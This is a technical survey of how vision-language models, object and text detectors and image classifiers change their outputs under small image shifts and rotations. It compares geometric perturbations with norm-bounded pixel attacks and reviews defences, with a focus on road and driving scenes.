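Larger and more recent vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model, still change their answers when a picture moves. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked such models simple questions about pictures shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%, though any single shift changed only 7% or 8% of answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and no after a shift of two pixels.

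Qwen3-VL, its successor, did no better in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026). The two-billion-parameter version changed 6.2% of its answers under shifts, and its answer changed at least once for 16.8% of images. Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. Answers flipped between right and wrong in both directions, 694 one way and 618 the other, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Comparing only average scores before and after a shift would have missed nearly all of these flips. Both studies used cyclic shifts, which move the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge, so that strip may cause part of the effect.

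In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier that labelled each part of an image from DINOv2's features had an average score of 0.762 on the original images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. The averages could be this close because the shift changed very little, or because it caused many small changes that cancelled out.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) reports the test closest to driving. It uses DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to label every pixel of street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset as road, car, person and so on. Ercan ran the network four times per image, once with the usual patch grid and three times with the grid offset by half a patch (horizontally, vertically or both), then realigned the outputs and averaged them. Averaging raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 52.90% to 53.53%. It would have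 gained nothing if the position of the grid made no difference.

The gain is modest, and some of it comes from averaging alone, since averaging over four whole-pixel shifts already reached 53.22%. It is larger along the outlines of objects, where a patch contains parts of both sides. In a related test with networks trained on video game scenes, the score within five pixels of an outline rose from 30.7% to 31.6% for DINOv3 and from 24.5% to 26.4% for DINOv2. Each image took 88 milliseconds instead of 21, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost two metres in the extra time.

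## One-pixel shifts in object detectors

Equivariance keeps a detector's boxes on their objects when the image shifts, and it also makes learning easier. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) explains that an equivariant network can locate an object in parts of the image where no training example contained one. Real detectors are only approximately equivariant. Strides in the backbone cause aliasing that carries into the later stages, and those stages add other steps where a one-pixel shift can change the output.

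### From feature map to final box

Most detectors make their predictions on a grid much coarser than the image. In an example from *YOLO-CIANNA* (2024), which describes a detector for galaxies in radio-telescope data, an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

In the classic design of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, the grid cell that contains an object's centre predicts its bounding box. If a pedestrian's centre moves from pixel 79 to pixel 80, it leaves the cell that covers pixels 64 to 79, and the neighbouring cell predicts the box from different features.

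Many detectors also use anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes at every grid position. During training, an anchor counts as a positive example if it overlaps a real object enough, and as background otherwise. Suppose an anchor and an object are both 32 pixels square and the object lies 10 pixels to the right of the anchor. Their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 22/42, or 52%. At 11 pixels it is 21/43, or 49%. With a threshold of 50%, this one-pixel shift changes the anchor's training label from positive to background.

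A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. A tiny change in confidence can therefore decide which box survives. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023) ran Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector, on two slightly different shifts of one picture. Both times it predicted three boxes, one of which overlapped the object by about 70%. That box had the highest confidence at one shift but not at the other.

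### The first measurement

Manfredi and Wang, who worked at the navigation company TomTom, set out in 2020 to measure the combined effect of all these steps. They gave each image four positions on its black canvas: the original one, and one pixel to the side, down, or both. They then asked how good and how bad a detector's AP50 could get if someone chose the position of every image. The difference between the two scores is the AP variation:

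ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst.

One cannot choose the best position for each image separately, because AP is calculated by ranking the predictions from all images together by confidence. A false detection in one image can reduce how much a correct detection in another adds to AP. COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, has 5,000 validation images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of positions.

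Manfredi and Wang approximate the highest and lowest possible AP with a greedy algorithm. To find the highest, it starts with every image unshifted, computes the AP of the whole dataset for each of the first image's four positions, and keeps the position that gives the highest AP. It then does the same for each remaining image. To find the lowest, it keeps the position that gives the lowest AP instead. One pass takes 20,000 AP computations, and further passes changed the gap between the highest and lowest AP by less than 1%. A greedy search can miss more extreme combinations of positions, so the true gap is at least as large as the reported one.

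They tested three detectors. RetinaNet predicts boxes from anchors in a single pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and CenterNet detects peaks in a map of object centres without using anchors. The table gives AP50 on COCO for shifts of at most one pixel, and the last column gives the gap on a second dataset of aerial images.

| Detector | Unshifted | Worst shifts | Best shifts | Gap | Gap on aerial images |
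|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

These gaps are as large as the differences between the detectors. With its worst shifts, Faster R-CNN scores below an unshifted RetinaNet.

The gap compares two selections made image by image using the correct answers, so it doesn't measure the loss to expect when a camera moves by a pixel. The unshifted score lies near the middle of the range, and Manfredi and Wang treat it as the average case. If every image moved by a random pixel, the overall score would probably stay about the same, while individual detections appeared, disappeared or changed class. In one of their examples, RetinaNet labels the same animal an elephant in one version of the picture and a cow in the other.

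Some of the gap could come from the scoring. Borji found that when the true boxes are used as predictions, shifting them by one pixel lowers their mAP by 23%. But that score includes strict overlap thresholds. AP50 requires only 50% overlap, so a one-pixel error matters only for very small boxes and for boxes that were already close to failing. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from detections that the network loses, mislabels or ranks differently.

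When Manfredi and Wang allowed larger shifts, the gap between RetinaNet's best and worst scores on 100 random images grew from 6.2 points at one pixel to 11.5 at three, 16.7 at seven and 21.5 at fifteen. Part of this growth occurs because shifts of up to fifteen pixels give 256 versions of each image instead of four. The best and worst of 256 results will be further apart than the best and worst of four, even if large shifts do no more harm than small ones. At fifteen pixels, the worst and best scores, 53.6 and 75.1, were again almost equally far from the unshifted score of 64.2.

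The black canvas keeps the whole scene in view, so the experiment doesn't test the effect that Shifman and Weiss studied, in which new scenery enters the frame when a camera turns.

### What helped and what did not

Manfredi and Wang first retrained two of the detectors with Zhang's blur before each subsampling step. The gap for Faster R-CNN fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, with almost no change in accuracy. The size of the improvement for RetinaNet is uncertain, because the paper states a gap of 3.4 points but lists worst and best scores of 51.4 and 58.6, which are 7.2 apart. The corresponding gap in mAP narrowed from 2.2 to 1.4, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The blur may also work poorly for small objects, which matter most at a distance. *The Importance of Anti-Aliasing in Tiny Object Detection* (2023) found such filters unpromising for objects a few pixels across and instead used wavelets,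 which split a signal into coarse and fine parts.

Next they tested the coarse output grid as a cause. CenterNet normally predicts at every fourth pixel, so they added two layers to bring its output up to the full resolution of the image. The gap fell only from 8.1 to 7.6, though it should have nearly closed if the coarse grid were the main cause. Accuracy also dropped by 1.2 points. The denser output has 16 times as many positions, nearly all of them background, which makes training harder, so the test does not fully rule out the coarse grid as the main cause.

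Azulay and Weiss had explained classifiers' sensitivity to shifts by photographers' habit of putting their subjects in the middle of the frame. Objects in aerial images have no preferred position, so Manfredi and Wang tested this explanation by retraining all three detectors on DOTA, a dataset of 2,806 large aerial images with 188,282 labelled objects. The gaps shrank, most of all for CenterNet, but remained near five or six points, so photographers' habits explain at most a small part of the problem.

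Augmentation did not prevent the problem either. CenterNet was the only one of the three detectors trained with random crops, and it had the largest gap. This is weak evidence because CenterNet also has a different backbone and replaces non-maximum suppression with a simpler search for peaks. Zhao and colleagues varied only the augmentation. They trained Faster R-CNN on 128 by 128 pixel crops, once with the main object always in the centre and once with it at random positions up to 64 pixels away. The model trained on centred objects worked only when the object was near the centre. The model trained on random positions did well on average over nearly the whole range, but on individual pictures it still performed badly at groups of neighbouring shifts.

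Manfredi and Wang's last attempt used the variation by running each detector on all four versions of an image, moving the boxes back into place and merging them with non-maximum suppression. CenterNet's AP50 rose from 53.0 to 55.2, about halfway to its best-shift score. mAP rose by 1.0 for CenterNet, 0.8 for Faster R-CNN and 0.2 for RetinaNet. Running a detector four times takes four times as long, which is hard to justify in a car for such small gains.

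### A text detector under the same test

A system that reads signs has to find the text first. Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022), in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, studied CRAFT, a network that marks characters in photographs. To isolate the cause of its sensitivity to shifts, they trained a version of it on simple images of a white "×" on a black background, with the symbol at every fourth pixel position. They then moved the symbol one pixel at a time and recorded the network's strongest response, which varied between 0.4 and 1.0 in a pattern that repeated every four pixels.

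The period matches the spacing of the training examples, so the network had learned those positions and generalised badly to the ones between them. An equivariant network could not have performed differently at different positions. Glitzner and colleagues removed most of the swing by replacing the strided layers with average pooling.

Results on real photographs were less encouraging. With horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels either way, the best and worst scores (which combine precision and recall) differed by 12.9 points on one standard test set and by 21.7 on another, which has more and smaller text. Average pooling reduced these gaps to 11.8 and 17.6. Here the crops moved within a larger picture, so new content entered at the edges. The gaps remained even though the training data had been augmented with shifted and rotated images.

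### Current detectors and road images

Few published studies measure how one-pixel shifts affect current detectors. Manfredi and Wang tested detectors from before 2020, and newer robustness studies mostly examine other kinds of change. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tests several recent YOLO models and RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, on 59 kinds of image damage at five strengths each, concentrating on low-level damage such as noise, blur, compression and camera faults. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) warns that rotating or scaling test images could lower their quality and so skew a robustness score.

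That warning has some merit, since artificial rotation interpolates pixel values. But according to the same paper, most YOLO models also interpolate pixel values, because they automatically resize their input with bilinear interpolation. If a model shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width, a one-pixel shift in the camera image becomes a third of a pixel in the network's input. Sub-pixel shifts are therefore the normal case for these detectors, and tests that shift the network's input by whole pixels miss them.

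Evidence about transformer detectors is mostly indirect. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023) reports that shifts of a few pixels cut the classification accuracy of Twins, an image transformer, from 80.57% to 62.40%. Twins computes attention within windows and on subsampled maps, which adds further grids to the patch grid. But a detector with such a backbone could do better or worse than the classifier.

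Controlled tests of small shifts on road images are rare too. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to cover transfer between regions, rare signs, unclear images and recognition from descriptions, but not small shifts. The usual score for lane detection would barely change if a predicted lane were slightly displaced. According to *OMR* (2024), a study of lane detection in video, evaluators treat each lane as a stripe 30 pixels wide and accept a prediction that overlaps the true stripe by more than 50%. A vertical stripe displaced sideways by one pixel still overlaps by 29/31, or 94%, and the prediction fails only when the displacement reaches ten pixels. A one-pixel shift in the image therefore lowers this score only if it causes the network to miss a lane or badly misplace it.

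Such tests can be run without labelled footage. Zhao and colleagues suggest shifting an image many times, moving the predicted boxes back and using their average in place of the true box. In their example, the resulting map of good and bad shifts closely resembled the one based on real labels. This method would reveal boxes that appear at some shifts but not others, but it cannot reveal an object that the detector misses at every shift.

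### Objects in unusual poses

Research on rotation has studied rotating objects more than rotating cameras. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rendered 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects in random positions and orientations on a plain background, and showed the pictures to the classifier Inception-v3. It recognised the objects in 83% of ordinary views, but across all poses the median accuracy per object was 3%. For example, it classified a school bus correctly from the front but could label the same bus a snowplow when it was on its side.

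They also looked for the smallest change that made a correct answer wrong. The typical values were 8.0 degrees of pitch, 9.2 of roll and 10.3 of yaw, or a movement of 2 pixels horizontally or 4.5 vertically. Smaller harmful changes may exist, because the search tried only 100 random values per parameter across the full range. The starting poses were random ones that the classifier happened to get right, often far from normal views, so a car seen from an ordinary angle may tolerate larger changes.

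About 75% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled the detector YOLOv3. Training AlexNet, another classifier, on the failures reduced its error rate from 99.7% to 6.7% for the objects it trained on, but it still failed on 89% of poses of other objects from the same classes. Turning an object in space, as when a lorry overturns, reveals hidden surfaces. This makes it a different problem from rotating an image, as when a camera comes loose.

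Newer detectors still have trouble with rotated objects. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut one object out of a COCO photograph, filled the hole with generated background and put the object back rotated or in another place. They tested Faster R-CNN and four newer designs, including YOLO26 and the transformer detectors RF-DETR and D-FINE. AP50 fell to 57% of its normal value for rotated objects, averaged over the angles tested, and to 94% for objects in a new place. Rotation nearly doubled the number of missed objects but raised false detections by only 6%.

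The changes were large, with the method allowing rotations of 45 degrees and shifts of 40% of the image size. The scene around the object also stayed upright, whereas camera roll rotates the whole image. The results therefore give no estimate of the effect of a one-degree roll. They do suggest that current detectors still depend on familiar orientations and usually fail by missing an object rather than mislabeling it.

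### Flicker and tracking

The image a car's detector receives moves a little in each frame. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes the result as flicker, where an object's confidence dips below the threshold and its box vanishes, although consecutive frames look almost the same. The text detector's response in the "×" test shows how movement alone could cause this. If the response swings between 0.4 and 1.0 every four pixels, an object that drifts one pixel per frame falls below a threshold of 0.5 at least once every four frames.

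The next module, the tracker, links detections from successive frames into tracks. Many trackers confirm a new track only after several detections, to avoid reacting to false ones. *Albireo* (2026) explains that a tracker without a rescue rule can delete a confirmed track after one missed frame. The tracker then treats the returning object as new and leaves it out of the output for several more frames, until the new track has enough detections.

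When a detector briefly misses an object, a tracker can predict the object's position. According to *CORT* (2024), a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's motion from its past positions, compensates well for some missed detections once the tracker has confirmed a track. But the prediction becomes less reliable with every frame. *Albireo* uses it in place of a detection for at most two consecutive frames, because allowing five or eight retained outdated boxes and reduced accuracy. Classification errors can also disrupt tracking. In an example from *CORT*, the detector briefly misclassifies a car as a bus, which leaves the car's track without a detection and starts a second, tentative track.

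Even when a detector never loses an object, a shaking box can distort the object's estimated speed. At ten frames per second, a box that jumps 20 centimetres between frames implies a speed of two metres per second if nothing smooths the estimate. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows a stationary vehicle whose shaking box led the system to forecast that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic. According to the paper, a good tracker hides much of this instability but needs extra computing time and careful manual tuning.

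Accuracy scores do not capture how much a detector's boxes jitter between frames, because they are computed on each frame separately. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) proposed measuring how much a box's error varies along an object's path. By this measure, a box that is always 10% too far to the left is perfectly stable, while one that jumps from side to side around the right position is unstable even if its average error is zero.

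The Stability Index of Wang, Meng and colleagues extends this idea to 3D boxes. It compares two predictions for the same object in consecutive frames, after removing the object's real movement:

SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3.

The three terms in brackets stand for location, size and heading. Each is the overlap of the two boxes when they differ in that property alone, and the heading term is zero if the headings differ by 45 degrees or more. The factor SI_c measures the stability of the confidence. It is 1 minus the ratio of the change in confidence to the spread between the detector's 1st and 99th percentile scores, with a minimum of zero.

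If the box around a 4.5-metre car slips 20 centimetres lengthwise between two frames, the location term is 4.3/4.7, or 0.91. The other two terms are 1, so the three terms average 0.97. If the confidence also falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the spread is 0.9, SI_c is 0.67 and the index drops to 0.65. Changes in confidence therefore affect the index heavily, which is reasonable because they make boxes disappear.

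Wang, Meng and colleagues computed the index for eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings. For vehicles, it ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 out of 100. They conclude that accuracy and stability have no evident correlation, but in their vehicle results the correlation is about 0.83 across the eleven detectors. The exception is TransFusion, which combines lidar with camera images. It was the most accurate detector, at 79.0, but its index of 82.3 was lower than that of six less accurate detectors. They suspect the reason is that images give only indirect information about 3D position. However, TransFusion's boxes were about as steady as those of the other detectors, and its lower score came from the confidence part of the index.

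The proposed remedy penalises inconsistency during training. The method takes two frames of the same scene, flips, rotates and scales each at random, undoes these changes in the predictions, and adds a penalty wherever the errors for the same object differ between the frames. Five rounds of this training raised the index of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, from 80.5 to 86.0 for vehicles and its accuracy from 73.7 to 74.5, without slowing the finished detector.

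A single frame was enough for most of this gain. When both copies came from the same moment and differed only in how the method had flipped, rotated and scaled them, the index reached 85.4, and accuracy rose further, to 75.6. Stronger augmentation without the penalty had little effect on stability. For cyclists, even the full method added less than one point, and for pedestrians, the most stable version was 1.7 points less accurate than the original. It is still unknown whether the same penalty would make a camera detector more stable under one-pixel shifts, because CenterPoint works from lidar and its training used much larger rotations than a camera mount would allow.

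## Rotations and shifts compared with norm-bounded pixel attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in a way that people hardly notice but that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. In most research on adversarial examples, attacks change pixel values within a norm limit and leave the content of the image where it is. A network that withstands such attacks counts as robust in this literature, but experiments give little evidence that it can also cope with a slightly tilted camera.

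### What a pixel norm measures

Suppose an image has a sharp vertical edge, with black (0) on the left and white (255) on the right. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, a column of white pixels turns black. Each changes by 255, about 32 times the common limit of 8, although a person would see the same picture. With bilinear interpolation, a shift by a fraction *a* of a pixel changes this column by 255*a*. The largest sideways shift guaranteed to stay within the limit for every image is therefore 8/255, or about 0.03 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is a camera yaw of roughly 0.002 degrees.

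Shifting an image of a plain grey wall by one pixel changes no pixel values. The norm of the pixel change from a shift depends on what is in the image, so no single ε can separate small movements from large ones.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports the norms of the changes to two 32-by-32-pixel pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted. A network mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the largest change was at least 87% of the full range.

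They also tested the opposite assumption, that two images close together in a norm look alike. In online studies with 399 participants in all, some people saw handwritten digits in which the researchers had changed about 4% of the pixels, a similar share to published attacks. The researchers had chosen these pixels to mislead people as well as networks. These participants named the original digit only 3% of the time. A small distance in a norm is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Training a network to give the same answer for every image within that distance may teach it some labels that people would reject.

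*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares a convolutional network's internal activations on two images and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. But strides and aliasing alter those activations when an image shifts, so LPIPS probably shares some of the sensitivity to shifts of the networks it would help to test.

### Three parameters instead of thousands

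Attackers usually find harmful pixel changes by following a gradient. They start from the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and calculate for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and goes back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step exceeds the limit.

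A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and a norm-bounded pixel attack can change each one separately. A rotation combined with a shift has three parameters: the angle θ and the distances δu and δv.

The large number of pixel values explains why norm-bounded attacks work and why they rarely happen by accident. If a network's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who knows the weights can change each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score. These small effects add up to 9.6. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.17. Real networks are not linear, but ordinary sensor noise is similarly unlikely to line up with their weights.

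Unlike a norm-bounded pixel attack, a rotation or shift doesn't require anyone to coordinate changes to individual pixels. Vibration or a bumped camera bracket can cause one accidentally, and a fleet of cars will encounter many of them.

The two kinds of test also need different access to the network. To compute the gradient, an attacker needs the network's parameters, or has to estimate the gradient with a substitute network or many queries. Testing rotations only requires running the network on rotated images and checking its outputs, so a carmaker can test a purchased detector without seeing its parameters.

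### The 775-point grid

Engstrom and colleagues tested three classifiers: a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Their most thorough attack tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. The resulting score is worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every combination.

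These movements are much larger than a loose camera mount would cause. A 24-pixel shift in a 299-pixel-wide image is proportional to a 128-pixel shift in a nuScenes frame, or about six degrees of yaw. The grid is also coarse, with angles two degrees apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart, so it contains no smaller movements.

The table gives the percentage of test images that the ordinary networks classified correctly when the images were unchanged and under each of four attacks that vary in thoroughness.

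| Dataset | Unchanged | One random transformation | Worst of ten random | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

Shifts alone lowered worst-case accuracy to 60.4% on ImageNet and 66.2% on CIFAR-10, while rotations alone lowered it to 45.0% and 24.7%. Rotation looks more harmful here, though a rotation range of 30 degrees and a shift range of 10% are hardly comparable.

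Most images had only a few harmful transformations, but a significant fraction failed on 20% or more of the grid. A network could fail at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond that, so testing only the two ends of a permitted range can miss errors in between.

Newer tests with smaller shifts still show a substantial loss of accuracy. Michaeli and Soudry tested two ordinary versions of the transformer XCiT on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Worst-case accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the small version and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller nano version. Their half-pixel test, with the same number of shifts but a reach of only three pixels, gave almost the same results (71.3% and 52.9%). The loss therefore did not depend much on the distance moved, which fits the explanation that it depends on the content's position relative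 to the sampling grid. The shifts were cyclic, which may account for part of the loss.

The evidence on rotation is more encouraging for current backbones. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features that four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the one inside Qwen2.5-VL) compute for a picture and for a rotated copy. The two sets of features remained very similar for rotations up to about 30 degrees. But high similarity does not guarantee the same output. Shifman and Weiss had found that a one-pixel shift could change which picture DINOv2's features matched best, even when the label stayed the same.

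### Why following the gradient fails

Bilinear interpolation makes the loss differentiable in θ, δu and δv, except at occasional kinks, so an attacker can follow its gradient, as in pixel attacks. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps, each in the direction that increased the loss fastest.

The 200-step gradient search reduced ImageNet accuracy to 63.1%, compared with 31.4% for the grid search. A single random transformation reduced it to 63.4%, so the gradient search was barely more effective. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less effective than a single random transformation. Relying on the gradient search alone would have made these networks seem far more robust than they were.

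Plots of the loss against angle and shift show why gradient ascent can miss the most damaging rotations and shifts. The loss surface has many low peaks, and gradient ascent stops at a nearby one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but large flat areas give the search no direction to climb. For norm-bounded attacks, earlier researchers found that the peaks all have roughly the same high loss, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches.

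Ten random tries avoid this problem because they do not depend on the local slope. If a share q of the permitted transformations fools the network on some image, ten independent tries find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

If a fraction q of the possible transformations cause an error on an image, ten random tries find at least one of them with a probability of 89% for q = 20%, 40% for q = 5% and only about 10% for q = 1%. Random sampling works well on images with many harmful transformations and misses most of those with few. This fits the ImageNet results, where ten random tries lowered accuracy to 47.8% and a grid search lowered it to 31.4%. The grid search skips transformations between its grid points, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 31.4%. The rotation angle and the two shifts are only three parameters, few enough for exhaustive tests or for global search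 algorithms, which don't get stuck at local maxima.

The small number of parameters seems to be what defeats the gradient, more than the fact that the image content moves. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own displacement. Their attack minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow,

where L_adv is low when the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The constant τ sets how smooth the deformation has to be. Shifting the whole image costs nothing under this penalty, because all its pixels move together. A CIFAR-10 image now has 2,048 parameters instead of three, and an ordinary gradient-based optimiser succeeded on 99.6% of attempts against one network and 98.8% against another.

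Xiao and colleagues showed 93 participants pairs of images for two seconds, one original and one deformed, and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 judgements, they chose the deformed image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference. A camera that turns in its mount cannot cause such deformations, because a rigid rotation moves neighbouring points in a fixed pattern, so the three-parameter attack is more realistic for driving.

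### Black corners, harder training and voting

Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves black triangles in their place. The missing content or the triangles may have caused the networks to fail. To test whether missing content was responsible, Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on these padded images. The grid still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content was not the main cause.

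Next they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 8.1% with black filling and 5.4% with mirrored filling. The filling mattered more for networks trained on random rotations and shifts. One trained with black filling reached 59.9% on the grid when the test also used black, but 40.6% when the test used mirrored edges, so its apparent robustness came partly from familiarity with black triangles. A real camera produces neither kind of filling, so a network trained on artificially rotated images may do worse on the road than in such a test.

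Several training methods and one test-time addition changed the results. The table compares accuracy on unchanged images with accuracy on the full grid.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without random crops | 90.3 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| Standard training (with random crops) | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
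| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data helped a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the grid by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. The ImageNet network did better on randomly rotated images (68.6%) than on upright ones (66.0%), presumably because it had rarely trained on upright images.

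Worst-of-ten training borrows from the defence against pixel attacks the idea of training on the most harmful version of each image. Searching the full grid for that version would take hundreds of times longer than normal training. Engstrom and colleagues instead apply ten random transformations to each training image, run the network on all ten results (ten forward passes) and train only on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as normal training, because each image needs ten forward passes instead of one but still only one backward pass, the gradient calculation from which the network learns. On ImageNet, the method raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points over standard training without lowering accuracy on unchanged images.

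Voting does not change the trained network. The software makes several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the label that the network gives most often. This works because only a minority of transformations are harmful for most images, so a few more random movements usually lead away from them. Without suitable training, voting can reduce accuracy. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.4%, and the standard MNIST network's accuracy on the grid from 26.0% to 18.8%.

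Even the best combination left ImageNet accuracy almost 20 points below its normal level. Researchers have yet to show how much worst-of-ten training would help with rotations of up to one or two degrees, where the initial loss would be much smaller. Voting also multiplies the running time, as it did when Manfredi and Wang merged the boxes from four shifted copies of an image.

### Does resistance to pixel attacks carry over?

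Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to rotations and shifts as largely orthogonal, meaning that improving one has little effect on the other. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on pixel attacks newly computed for each image.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on the grid from 2.8% to 6.0%, but lowered it from 66.2% to 59.0% for shifts alone and from 24.7% to 21.0% for rotations alone. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.2%. The adversarially trained network kept 74% of its normal accuracy under shifts and 26% under rotations, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network. These results fit the claim of independence well.

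On MNIST, however, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%, and accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the first layer of such a network had learned a threshold. Most pixels of an MNIST image are exactly black, and the threshold removes any noise too weak to exceed it. This protects well against small changes in brightness but not against moving the digit. Photographs don't allow such a simple defence, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably the better guide to road scenes.

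Xiao and colleagues also tested their smooth deformations on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained against PGD gave the attacker's chosen label for 22.8% of fast gradient sign attacks and 49.2% of deformations. Across all their defended networks, deformations succeeded between 28% and 50% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the deformations, because the pixel attacks had to stay within a fixed limit, whereas the deformations were only penalised for being uneven.

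When Engstrom and colleagues applied a pixel attack to rotated and shifted images, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Tramèr and Boneh tested a stricter case, in which the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the two attacks. With a share β, their attack may rotate by up to 30β degrees, shift by up to 3β pixels and change pixel values by up to (1 − β)ε, so at β = 1/2 each part has half its normal strength. On networks trained against both kinds of attack, an attacker who could choose either one at full strength reduced accuracy to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on MNIST. The mixed attack reduced it to 56.0% and 62.6%. Mixing two norm-bounded attacks had a much smaller effect, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network can therefore pass separate tests of each kind of attack and still fail when a small movement and a small pixel change are combined.

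### The dispute over a trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, a developer cannot train for both kinds of robustness without some loss. Each input belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of numbers laid out in a grid like pixels. One strong feature, x₀, follows the class closely. The other d features each have mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d is tiny, so each one alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but their sum reveals it.

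A pixel attack with ε = 2η can reverse the mean of every weak feature at once while barely affecting x₀. To withstand it, a classifier has to rely on x₀. A rotation or shift can move x₀ to any of N positions and so hide it among the weak features. To withstand that, a classifier has to ignore x₀ and add up the rest, which leaves it open to the pixel attack. Tramèr and Boneh show that for every possible classifier, the average error rate under the two attacks is at least

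1/2 − O(1/√N).

As N grows, this approaches the error rate of a coin toss. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49, but shifts of up to one pixel give only N = 9, for which the bound is much weaker. The order of the weak features also carries no information in the model, whereas the parts of a real car keep their arrangement when the image moves.

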